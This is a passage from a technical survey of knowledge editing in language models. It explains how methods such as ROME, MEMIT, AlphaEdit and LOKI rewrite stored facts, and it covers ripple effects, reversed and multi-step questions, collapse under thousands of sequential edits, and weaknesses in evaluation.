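Multiplying the added matrix by any other key $k_j$ shows how far that key's readout moves. It moves by $p(k_*, k_j)$ times the intended change, where

$$p(k_*, k_j) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Hu, Cao and colleagues derived this coefficient in *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) and pointed out that it measures how similar the two keys are after whitening. At $p = 0$ the other fact's readout stays the same, and at $p = 1$ it receives the whole change.

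Take the memory with two facts, in which the Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0) and the Colosseum the key (0.6, 0.8). Suppose an editor moves the Colosseum to Paris. A plain overwrite would shift the Eiffel Tower's readout by 0.6 of the change. For the whitened edit,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_{\text{Colosseum}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

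This vector is perpendicular to the Eiffel Tower's key, so $p = 0$ and the edit doesn't change the output for the Eiffel Tower, even though the two keys are far from perpendicular.

Adding a third fact, the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, with the key (0, 1), raises the last entry of $C$ to 1.64 and changes $C^{-1}k_{\text{Colosseum}}$ to (0.3, 0.4). The dot product of this vector with the Colosseum's own key is 0.5, with the Eiffel Tower's 0.3 and with the Brandenburg Gate's 0.4. The same edit therefore spills over to the Eiffel Tower with $p = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ and to the Brandenburg Gate with $p = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. The Colosseum's key is now 0.6 times the first key plus 0.8 times the third, so any matrix must return the same mixture of their readouts for it. Any edit that changes the Colosseum's readout must therefore change at least one of the other two, and whitening only minimizes the total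 squared change across the stored facts.

Let $q = k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$. If $k_*$ is one of the stored keys, the squares of $p$ over all the other stored keys add up to $1/q - 1$. This total is 0 in the first example, where $q = 1$, and 1 in the second, where $q = 0.5$. With $n$ keys that fill $d$ dimensions, $q$ averages $d/n$, so a typical edit has a total squared spill of about $n/d - 1$. If a memory holds ten facts per dimension, the squared collateral changes add up to about nine times the square of the intended change, although each of the other facts changes only slightly. Editing a fact with an unusual key spills less, because $q$ is larger.

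The coefficient also depends on which fact is edited. In the example with three facts, editing the Colosseum fact shifts the Eiffel Tower fact by 0.6 of the change, but editing the Eiffel Tower fact shifts the Colosseum fact by only 0.37 of the change.

### What MEMIT adds

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, changes many at once and spreads the change over several layers. Put the keys of the new facts side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_1$, and let each column of $R$ be the new value for that key minus what $W$ returns now. The change to one layer is then

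$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[k k^\top]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over keys from ordinary text, and $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones. The term $K_1K_1^\top$ accounts for overlaps among the new keys.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference between the two objectives as how they treat the new value. ROME requires it exactly, while MEMIT adds any squared shortfall to the error it minimizes. For a single fact in a single layer, MEMIT's formula gives the ROME edit multiplied by $q/(1+q)$, where $q$ is calculated from $C_0$. A larger $\lambda$ makes this fraction smaller, so the edit has less effect on both its target and everything else.

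In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain after layer 8, at the subject's last token. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target. MEMIT runs the model again and edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remaining difference, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J at once, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 98.9 per cent of the original prompts and 88.6 per cent of rewordings. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the true answer was still more probable than the new one 73.7 per cent of the time, down from 83.5 per cent before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50 per cent on all three measures because its damage accumulates. With only a few edits, ROME did better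 than MEMIT on rewordings and slightly worse on neighbouring subjects, which Meng and colleagues attributed to ROME's exact constraint.

### Overlap between facts in real models

Hu and colleagues measured $p$ in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. They chose 128 facts from CounterFact that every model completed correctly, read each key at the subject's last token and calculated $p$ for all 128 × 128 pairs in each layer. Different facts overlapped in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, but a few pairs overlapped strongly. The values clustered more tightly around zero in larger models.

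One such pair is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues report that the pair's overlap in the first layer is above 0.95 in four models, and 1.00 in GPT-J. Their full tables show slightly lower values in some directions. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap is 0.98 when editing Mayakovsky and 0.87 when editing Bukovsky. They conclude that a first-layer edit making Mayakovsky a native speaker of French would do the same to Bukovsky.

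The spelling of the names is a likelier explanation for these overlaps than the one they give, which is that the facts are closely related. In GPT-J, seven pairs had an overlap of 1.00 in the first layer, and the next highest value was 0.13. One of the seven was the same subject in two wordings. The other six pairs each shared an ending, such as Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, or "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1". GPT-J runs attention and the MLP block side by side, so its first MLP block receives information only about the current token. If two names end in the same token, their keys there are identical. Editing methods work in later layers, where the keys also reflect the earlier parts of the name.

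The trend with model size is also hard to interpret. Even random keys are closer to perpendicular when they are wider. After whitening, two random keys would typically overlap by about 0.018 at the width of GPT-2 Small's hidden layer and 0.008 at GPT-J's. Hu and colleagues summarise the trend by kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are relative to its spread. Dividing every overlap by ten would leave the kurtosis unchanged, so kurtosis doesn't measure how large the overlaps are. The 128 facts are also on mixed subjects, so they include few close neighbours, which are the facts an edit is most likely to disturb.

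$p$ measures how far a readout moves, but whether the answer changes also depends on the decoding margin and on later layers. Overlap between keys also doesn't show that a layer stores the facts, since any subject produces a key in every layer. The measurement shows that whitening doesn't remove all overlap in these models, but it doesn't show how many other answers an edit would change.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compares a related measure, GradSim, with the answers edited models give. GradSim is the similarity between the gradients of two facts, which are the directions in which training on each fact would move the weights. For a single weight matrix, each gradient is an outer product of an error and a key, so GradSim combines the similarity of the keys with that of the errors. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*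 (2024) likewise argues that unwanted side effects come mainly from correlations in the model's internal space.

### Why generalisation and locality pull against each other

A reworded question about the Eiffel Tower usually produces a slightly different key, and a question about the Louvre produces another. The edit affects each answer in proportion to $p$, the overlap between that question's key and the edited key. Suppose that "Paris" leads "Rome" by 1 for both questions before the edit, and that the edit reverses this lead for the original wording. The lead at overlap $p$ becomes $1 - 2p$, so the answer changes to "Rome" wherever $p$ is above 0.5. The editor wants this change for the rewording but not for the Louvre. Doubling the size of the edit lowers the threshold to 0.25, which changes the answers to more rewordings but also to more questions about neighbouring facts. Halving it raises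 the threshold to 1, so "Rome" only ties with "Paris" even on the original wording.

The results of Meng and colleagues for GPT-J show this pull. All figures are percentages of CounterFact prompts.

| Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
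| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Limiting how far fine-tuning may move each weight preserved the neighbours, but the edit failed to carry over to about half of the rewordings. ROME did well on both, so the trade-off is not fixed. Averaging over random snippets and whitening both help an editor find a key that separates rewordings from neighbours, which can improve both scores. But where rewordings overlap with the edited key no more than neighbours do, no single outer product can change the rewordings and leave the neighbours unchanged. MEMIT still showed a trade-off for some relations, such as which sport an athlete plays.

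The depth of an edit also affects how well it carries over to rephrased questions. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the subject's key in original and reworded prompts for 500 edits in GPT-J. The average cosine similarity between the two keys fell from about 0.80 in layer 5 to 0.50 in layer 25. After ROME edits to layer 5, the model gave the new answer to 92.5 per cent of rephrased questions, compared with 31.7 per cent after edits to layer 20. The theory predicts this drop, but the cosines are for keys before whitening. The drop may also arise partly because a late edit leaves fewer layers to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

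### Other questions about the same subject

Some tests ask what else changes when a fact does. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced the benchmark RippleEdits, which checks six things. For an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, it asks whether

- the relation also holds in reverse and fits other family relations;
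- the model can name the new sibling's profession when asked about Prince's siblings;
- it can name the siblings of "the founder of Paisley Park Records", who is Prince;
- the edit carries over to his full name, Prince Roger Nelson;
- Prince keeps his existing siblings;
- unrelated facts about him, such as who his mother was, stay the same.

The benchmark counts a question only if the edit succeeded and the model answered the question correctly before it. ROME, MEMIT and MEND (which trains a second network to produce edits) averaged between 38 and 66 per cent across the models and datasets. The edits carried over well to another name for the subject, scoring at least 86.8 per cent in every setting.

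The result of the last test follows from how ROME chooses its key. At the end of the subject's name, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in" produce the same key, so $p$ is exactly 1. The edit therefore adds the same vector to the residual stream for both prompts, and the model can complete the second correctly only if later layers filter it out. After ROME edits, GPT-2 answered only 37.6 per cent of such unrelated questions about the subject correctly. CounterFact's locality score doesn't measure this damage because it tests other subjects.

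More recently, Park and Jo ran RippleEdits on models that fill in masked words in any order. These models scored within or above the range of two left-to-right models, but the scores are hard to compare because each covers only the edits that succeeded for that model, which numbered between 18 and 99.

### Reversed questions

If someone edits a model to state that Paris is the capital of England, it should also answer "Paris" to the reversed question, "What is the capital of England?" Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested nine methods on such reversed questions. With AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME, Llama 3 8B recalled 98.45 per cent of the edited facts in the original direction but 0.88 per cent in reverse. Most methods did not even make the right answer to the reversed question more probable.

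A matrix memory predicts that editing a fact in one direction need not change it in the other. The edit stores a value under the key for Paris, while the reversed question produces the key for England, and the two keys need not overlap. In principle the same weights contain the reverse association, because multiplying the transposed matrix by the value returns the key, but a transformer never does this multiplication. In a holographic memory, by contrast, each member of a bound pair retrieves the other.

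AlphaEdit writes its facts as outer products, so its failure doesn't show how a model stores what it learned in training. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) is better evidence of that. It trained models on statements of the form "A is B" and found that "B is A" became no more likely than a random alternative. Ordinary training also stored these facts in one direction, as a matrix memory does.

For facts from pretraining, the gap is much smaller, probably because the training text often states them in both directions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of facts when asked directly and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. When the thirteen models tested chose from a list of answers, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones. The study concludes that models store the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a model can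 also use each listed answer as a key, look it up in the forward direction, and pick the one that fits, so the result is equally compatible with one-way storage.

An editor can write a fact in both directions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a fact is available in a model from whether a given question can retrieve it. It also describes an edit that installs keys from both sides of a statement. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) instead looks for models whose internal structure already links the two directions.

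### Questions that take two steps

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested language models in *MQuAKE* on questions that each depend on a chain of two to four facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of the questions correctly. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3 per cent of the edited facts but answered only 7.4 per cent of the questions correctly. Letting the model write out its steps raised this to 19.9 per cent.

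He and colleagues showed that part of the failure comes from the order of the layers. If an edit changes the Burj Khalifa's location to Spain, the model may still fail when asked which country the world's tallest building is in. The question doesn't name the building, so the model has to identify it first, and by then it may have passed the layer with the edit. Editing a later layer should therefore work better when the fact is needed for the second step, and an earlier layer when it is needed for the first. They tested this with ROME in GPT-J, writing the same fact into one or more layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two-step questions, and on CounterFact's rewordings and neighbours.

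| Edited layers | First step edited | Second step edited | Rewordings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 99.5 | 76.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 73.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 100.0 | 50.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 99.5 | 17.0 |

Storing six copies of the fact let the network retrieve it at more points in the computation, but also made the network give the new answer for most neighbouring facts.

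The stored value also causes part of the failure. An associative memory can chain two lookups only if the result of the first works as a key for the second. Training on a new fact produces whatever vector makes the model output "Japan", and that vector need not resemble the one the model forms when it reads the word "Japan". Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found evidence of this mismatch in Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning taught the model a person's new country, but in a question about that country's head of state, the vector at the phrase referring to her country was no closer to the vector for the new country than before. When Shi replaced it with the model's own vector for the new country, accuracy roughly doubled, to about 54 per cent.

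Shi's editing method, LEGIBLE, adds this requirement to fine-tuning. It trains the model's vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of [person]" to match the vector the original model forms when it reads the new country's name. It also trains the vectors for a few other people to stay the same. On 213 questions in which an edited fact leads to an unedited one, LEGIBLE produced the best results so far.

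| Qwen2.5-7B | Two-step questions (per cent) | Neighbours kept (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts, no edit | 54 | |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 42 |
| CaKE, fine-tuning with added reasoning examples | 27 | 39 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 66 |

The edited model thus combined new facts more often than the original model combined its own. A 14-billion-parameter version did too, at 78 per cent compared with 61. LEGIBLE also scored 63 per cent on the RippleEdits questions of this type, compared with 31 for CaKE, but LEGIBLE still lost a third of the neighbouring facts. Three models edited with AlphaEdit kept at least 93 per cent of those facts and answered 46 to 53 per cent of the two-step questions. But they answered at most 12 per cent when the edit concerned the second step, which fits He and colleagues' explanation for ROME.

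### Consequences that need inference

Memory theory does not address every failure on these tests. Suppose an edit gives Prince a new brother. The brother's mother should then be Prince's mother too, but this follows from a rule about families, and an associative memory contains no such rule. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8 per cent of such logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each edit. The theory makes no prediction about this difference because it doesn't specify which facts should change.

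Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights. When Cohen and colleagues began each question with "Imagine that" and the new fact, LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average than after a ROME edit. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can apply whatever rules it has learned to the new fact. Prompting had a similar benefit on reversed questions. Llama 3 8B answered 51.78 per cent of them when the prompt included the new fact and some examples.

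An editor can also work out the consequences of a change beforehand and write them in as further associations. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) does this for chains in MQuAKE that contain several edits. Its method is given the main edit, the other changed facts in the chain, and a set of facts to preserve. On Llama 3 8B it scored 9.4 per cent higher than GLAME, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, and its lead was larger on longer chains. The score only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one, which is an easier test than having the model produce the new answer.

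## Changing thousands of facts in sequence

Facts change one after another, so keeping a model up to date means editing weights that already contain earlier edits. The last section's methods allow this in principle, because their formulas apply to any weights, but ROME and MEMIT ruined models after a few dozen or a few hundred edits made one at a time.

### Older results on continual writing

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involve the number one, then on sums that involve two. As it learned the second set, it rapidly lost the ability to answer the first. They called this *catastrophic interference*, and it is the same problem as the catastrophic forgetting that sparse networks reduce. Training on the new sums changed the shared weights, and nothing in that training preserved the old answers.

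A Hopfield network is a correlation matrix memory in which each pattern serves as its own key and each output becomes the next input. Adding new patterns can disrupt recall of old ones, even when no update is meant to change them. If the patterns are random, recall works until the network holds about 0.138 patterns per neuron, or 138 patterns for 1,000 neurons. Beyond this point, the network loses nearly all its patterns together, because crosstalk affects old and new ones equally.

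Giorgio Parisi showed in 1986 that limiting the size of each weight avoids the collapse. New patterns then gradually overwrite old ones, and the network always retains the most recent. Such a memory is called a *palimpsest*, after parchment that scribes scraped clean and reused. It holds fewer patterns than a Hopfield network can at its best, but it can keep storing new ones indefinitely.

### How the disturbance adds up

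A single edit moves another fact's readout by $p$, the overlap between the two whitened keys, times the intended change. Hu and colleagues extended this to a sequence by adding up the contributions of $n$ edits:

$$D_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i$$

Here $D_j$ is the accumulated collateral change for fact $j$, and $\delta_i$ is the change that edit $i$ makes at its own key. If fact $j$ is an earlier edit, only later edits contribute to $D_j$, so the oldest edits accumulate the most collateral change.

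The squared length of $D_j$ shows how fast the disturbance grows. Writing $p_i$ for $p(k_i, k_j)$,

$$\lVert D_j\rVert^2 = \sum_i p_i^2\,\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq l} p_i\,p_l\,(\delta_i \cdot \delta_l)$$

If the overlaps are random with mean zero, the terms of the second sum cancel on average, and the disturbance grows with the square root of $n$. If the overlaps share a sign and the changes point partly in the same direction, the second sum contains about $n^2$ positive terms, and the disturbance grows in proportion to $n$.

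For a rough estimate, take Llama 3 8B, whose MLP blocks have 14,336 hidden neurons. Two unrelated keys of that width typically overlap by $1/\sqrt{14{,}336}$, or 0.008. After 10,000 unrelated edits of equal size, the disturbance to any other fact would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000}{14{,}336}} \approx 0.84$$

times the size of one edit. This is a calculation for ideal random keys, not a published result or a measurement. Even this overstates the danger, because the disturbance would point in a random direction among the 4,096 dimensions of the block's output. It would typically shift the score of any particular answer by only about 0.013 of what an edit aimed at that answer would.

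Hu and colleagues claim instead that interference accumulates linearly whenever keys overlap. Their measurements don't support this, since the overlaps they found had a mean of zero. They also edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME, and its confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them, but that decline doesn't establish a linear rate. Still, the square-root rule lasts only if the mean is extremely close to zero. With a mean overlap of 0.001 and changes that all point the same way, the linear part of the interference would overtake the random part after about 70 edits. After 10,000 edits, the linear part would be ten times the size of one edit. A mean that small would not be visible on the density plots Hu and colleagues use to show their overlaps.

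The sum also treats each $\delta_i$ as independent of the damage already done, but an editor can correct for that damage. If each edit's target value is fixed in advance, relative to the original weights, the edit removes whatever earlier edits left at its key and adds its own change. For random keys of width $d$, the expected squared disturbance becomes $1 - (1 - 1/d)^n$, which never exceeds the squared size of one edit. After 10,000 edits, the root-mean-square disturbance would reach 0.71 of an edit's size. About half of the first edit's change would remain by then, because the matrix would have become a palimpsest, in which new edits gradually erase old ones.

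MEMIT, by contrast, penalises distance from the matrix's current output when it searches for a new value, as Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*. Each edit therefore tends to build on the accumulated disturbance instead of removing it.

### Collapse after a hundred edits

In *LOKI*, Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) edited Llama 3 8B up to 1,000 times, one fact at a time, using ZsRE, a question-answering dataset used in many editing studies. LOKI is also the name of their own method. The table gives the average of edit success, generalisation and locality, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

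| Method | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| ROME | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| MEMIT | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| LOKI | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

ROME and MEMIT lost much of their accuracy after ten edits and kept almost none of it after 100. With random keys, 100 edits should disturb another fact by only 0.08 times the size of one edit.

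Sequential editing can't be failing for lack of room, because MEMIT put 10,000 new facts into GPT-J when it wrote them all at once. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two procedures in Llama 3 8B. When the edits were made in sequence, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 CounterFact edits, and the model also became much worse at judging the sentiment of sentences. Editing in one batch still worked at 10,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that overlapping keys are the fundamental reason sequential editing fails, but the keys overlap in a batch too. A batch editor can account for all these overlaps when it calculates the change, whereas a sequential editor has no information about later edits, and MEMIT doesn't account for the earlier ones either.

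### Why the models collapse

A fault in ROME's implementation caused part of its trouble. Its formula divides by $k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*$, which is always positive. But the original code mixed two kinds of key, one averaged over random snippets of text and one taken from the prompt alone. The divisor can then come close to zero, which can make a single edit large enough to disable the model. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) credits Gupta and colleagues with tracing ROME's collapse to these mismatched keys.

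Repairing the fault did not make ROME work over long sequences of edits. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) compared methods for continual editing, including the repaired version, R-ROME. On ZsRE, R-ROME averaged 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as ROME. Edits that disable the model may explain why some sequences end abruptly, but the others must fail for another reason.

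Correlated keys are another possible cause. The few strongly overlapping pairs that Hu and colleagues found could explain damage to particular facts, but not the loss of nearly everything after 100 edits. A small overlap shared by all the edited keys would do more damage. ROME and MEMIT estimate the covariance of keys from all the words in ordinary text, but make every edit at the end of a subject's name. If the keys at those positions share a direction that is rare elsewhere, whitening would leave it in place or even amplify it.

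The best-documented change is that the edited matrices grow. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that the norm of the edited matrix, a measure of its overall size, increased with the number of updates under every method tested, including fine-tuning confined to one place. According to *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), up to 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B made the norm more than ten times as large with MEMIT and twice as large with AlphaEdit, while the neighbouring layers did not change. All blocks add their output to the same residual stream, so a block whose matrix norm has grown tenfold can outweigh the others.

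*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes a feedback loop that could cause this growth. Earlier edits enlarge the matrix, so the search for the next value produces a longer vector, and writing that vector enlarges the matrix further. If each edit adds a matrix in a random direction with a norm 2 per cent of the original, the total norm after 10,000 edits is 2.2 times the original. With the feedback, if each edit's norm is 2 per cent of the current norm instead, the total is 7.4 times the original and keeps growing exponentially.

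The best evidence that norm growth is a cause of the collapse, and not only a symptom, comes from the same paper's remedy, NAS, which anchors the norms. NAS was the only strategy tested that showed no clear decline across the full sequences of 19,086 single edits from ZsRE and 20,877 from CounterFact.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, point to a different property of the weights. A weight matrix amplifies some of its *singular directions* much more than others. They found that a model's general abilities depend closely on the most amplified directions of the original matrix, and that repeated edits progressively disrupt these directions as the model collapses. Their method, REVIVE, removes the part of each update that would interfere with them. They report that it improved edits and preserved general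 abilities in sequences of up to 20,000 edits. The two accounts are compatible, because a large enough sum of edits will both enlarge a matrix and rotate its most amplified directions.

### How far the weights can drift

Liu and colleagues calculated how far a matrix can drift in the worst case. When MEMIT writes one fact at step $t$, the norm of its update is at most $\lVert r_t\rVert/(2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}})$, where $r_t$ is the desired change in the readout and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $C_0$, the term for the old keys in MEMIT's formula. If all the updates point in the same direction, the drift grows in proportion to the number of edits.

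AlphaEdit and similar methods also include the keys of all earlier edits in the inverse in that formula. The inverse then shrinks roughly as $1/t$, so the worst case grows logarithmically, like $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$.

Liu and colleagues' own update goes one step further. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

$$W_{t} = W_{t-1} + \lambda\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top A_t^{-1}$$

where $v_t$ is the new value, $\lambda$ sets the weight given to new facts, and $A_t$ is a running sum over the keys of old and new facts. The term in brackets is measured from what the matrix returns now, while Liu and colleagues define the wanted value relative to the original weights. Each edit thus takes account of everything that earlier edits did at its key. They prove that the weights after every step are exactly those that a single batch containing all the edits so far would have produced, apart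 from rounding errors, which can build up. The worst-case drift stays below a constant.

This fits the order in which the methods fail, but not how quickly they fail. The natural logarithm of the number of edits rises only from 7.6 at 2,000 edits to 9.2 at 10,000, so logarithmic drift alone can hardly explain why AlphaEdit has broken down by 10,000. The proof assumes that the changes $r_t$ never exceed a fixed length, which the feedback loop violates. The bounds are also for the case where all updates reinforce each other. If the updates pointed in random directions, MEMIT's drift would grow only with the square root of the number of edits, and AlphaEdit's would level off.

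### Writing where old keys are silent

AlphaEdit tries to confine its edits to directions that existing facts don't use. As Eskandar and colleagues describe it, the method collects the hidden responses to about 100,000 samples of text and finds the directions in which they hardly vary. It then builds a matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of a vector lying in these directions, known as the *null space*. The edit has the form $\Delta P$ and minimises

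$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K - V\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold the new keys and values and $K_p$ the keys of earlier edits. For an old key $k$ outside the null space, $Pk = 0$, so the edit leaves its readout alone. Earlier edits have weaker protection, because the last term only penalises changes to them.

In the memory with two facts, the Eiffel Tower had the key (1, 0) and the Colosseum had the key (0.6, 0.8). The Eiffel Tower's key doesn't use the second dimension, so an editor can change the Colosseum's fact there without affecting the Eiffel Tower's. The Colosseum's key has a component of only 0.8 in that dimension, so the edit has to be 1.25 times as strong to produce the full change. This produces the same matrix as the whitened edit. If the memory then stores a fact about the Brandenburg Gate with the key (0, 1), no unused direction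 remains.

A language model's keys also fill all the dimensions to some extent. AlphaEdit therefore counts a direction as unused if the responses vary in it by less than a threshold. A higher threshold includes more of the old facts in the protected space, while a lower one leaves less of each new key usable, so edits must be larger. The space also fills up as edits accumulate. AlphaEdit postpones the interference that memory theory predicts, which agrees with its slower decline in the table.

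Collecting the statistics for MEMIT or AlphaEdit took about 56 hours on one A100 processor for Llama 3 8B. LOKI avoids this step by using the null space of the weight matrix itself. The down-projection has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so at least 10,240 perpendicular input directions produce no output. LOKI restricts its changes to these directions. For each fact, it also chooses which layers to edit by estimating how strongly each layer's activity depends on the input and the final output.

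Eskandar and colleagues justify this with a theorem. Gradient descent changes the matrix by outer products of errors and keys, so a direction that no training key used should remain in the matrix's null space. Protecting old facts requires the converse, that old keys have no components in the null space. This can fail because training can leave the matrix insensitive to a direction in which old keys do have components, and an edit in that direction would change those keys' readouts. A random key would have 71 per cent of its squared length in those 10,240 directions.

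The evidence for LOKI is therefore mainly empirical. Its null space was closer to AlphaEdit's than a random space of equal dimension was, though far from identical. After 1,000 edits, the full method averaged 0.89, compared with 0.71 without the projection and 0.77 when restricted to AlphaEdit's fixed layers. Locality fell from 0.88 to 0.49 without the projection, so the projection protects other facts even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

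### Longer sequences

In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained auxiliary networks to turn the gradient for each new fact into a weight update. One network picks about half of the available layers, and another computes the changes to them. Training rewards updates that still preserve earlier edits several steps later, which the formulas behind ROME and MEMIT don't account for. The table shows the results, in per cent, for Llama 3 8B after 8,000 single edits. On CounterFact, the usual scoring only compares the new answer with the old one, while the strict scoring requires the new answer to be the model's top choice.

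| Test | Edit success | Rewordings | First 500 edits | Unrelated questions before editing | Unrelated questions after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 82.1 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 38.6 | 48.4 |
| CounterFact, usual scoring | 66.5 | 55.7 | 58.2 | 89.8 | 45.7 |
| CounterFact, strict scoring | 31.7 | 22.4 | 23.1 | 21.7 | 10.8 |

AlphaEdit scored 16.2 per cent for edit success on ZsRE in this test, and 11.6 per cent on CounterFact under strict scoring. Wang and colleagues continued the ZsRE sequence to 20,000 edits. HiEdit's editing performance remained strong, and the model did about as well on general language tasks as it had before editing. The other methods declined sharply after 5,000 edits.

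The results on ZsRE look like those of a palimpsest, because the oldest edits had faded a little but the memory had not collapsed. The average score on the original questions and their rewordings was only about six points lower for the first 500 edits than for all 8,000.

HiEdit's choice of layers mattered more for protecting old facts than for storing new ones. When Wang and colleagues chose layers at random instead, edit success on ZsRE stayed above 80 per cent, but the score on unrelated questions dropped from 48 to between 30 and 34. This agrees with the earlier evidence that an edit can succeed in many different layers.

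A new method by Chen and colleagues, called STO, concentrates on the values instead of the keys. They show that the updates for two facts $a$ and $b$ have the inner product

$$\langle \Delta_a, \Delta_b\rangle = (r_a \cdot r_b)\,(u_a \cdot u_b)$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the changes in the readout, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the whitened keys. Two updates can't reinforce each other if the changes in the readout are perpendicular, even when the keys overlap. These are the same cross terms that would make the accumulated disturbance grow linearly. STO adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in $r$, which pushes most of its components towards zero, so two facts are less likely to use the same ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average size of $r_a \cdot r_b$ dropped by more than half, and the search fitted the new answers almost as well as before.

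Perpendicular changes stop the movements in a readout from adding up in one direction, but some interference remains because each update still moves the readout of any overlapping key. Chen and colleagues wrote all their facts in single batches of 2,000 to 10,000, so their results don't show how well STO would work in a sequence of edits. The accumulation formula suggests it should help there too.

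### What the tests leave out

Results for long sequences of edits depend heavily on the test. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) criticised the common practice of *teacher forcing*, in which the test gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer before the model predicts the next one. A real user doesn't supply part of the answer, so a model can pass the test and still answer wrongly.

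Later studies have begun to report stricter scores alongside the usual ones. After MEMIT wrote 2,000 ZsRE facts into GPT-2 XL in one batch, Chen and colleagues measured 85.0 per cent success with teacher forcing, but 61.2 per cent when the model had to produce the exact answer on its own. For reworded prompts, the figures were 80.7 and 52.2 per cent. HiEdit's success on CounterFact halved under strict scoring.

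Locality scores can also be misleading. On ZsRE, HiEdit raised the score on unrelated questions from 38.6 to 48.4 per cent. Edits that changed only the targeted facts would have left that score the same. The test counts correct answers, so gains on some questions can hide losses on others, and thousands of edits in the same format may have taught the model how to answer questions in that format.

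Chen and colleagues therefore compared the model's predictions before and after editing, whether or not those predictions were correct. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B, both methods had nearly perfect success rates (99.2 per cent for MEMIT). But the most likely next token stayed the same in only 41.9 per cent of the control cases with MEMIT, compared with 70.0 per cent with STO.

### A budget of thirteen edits

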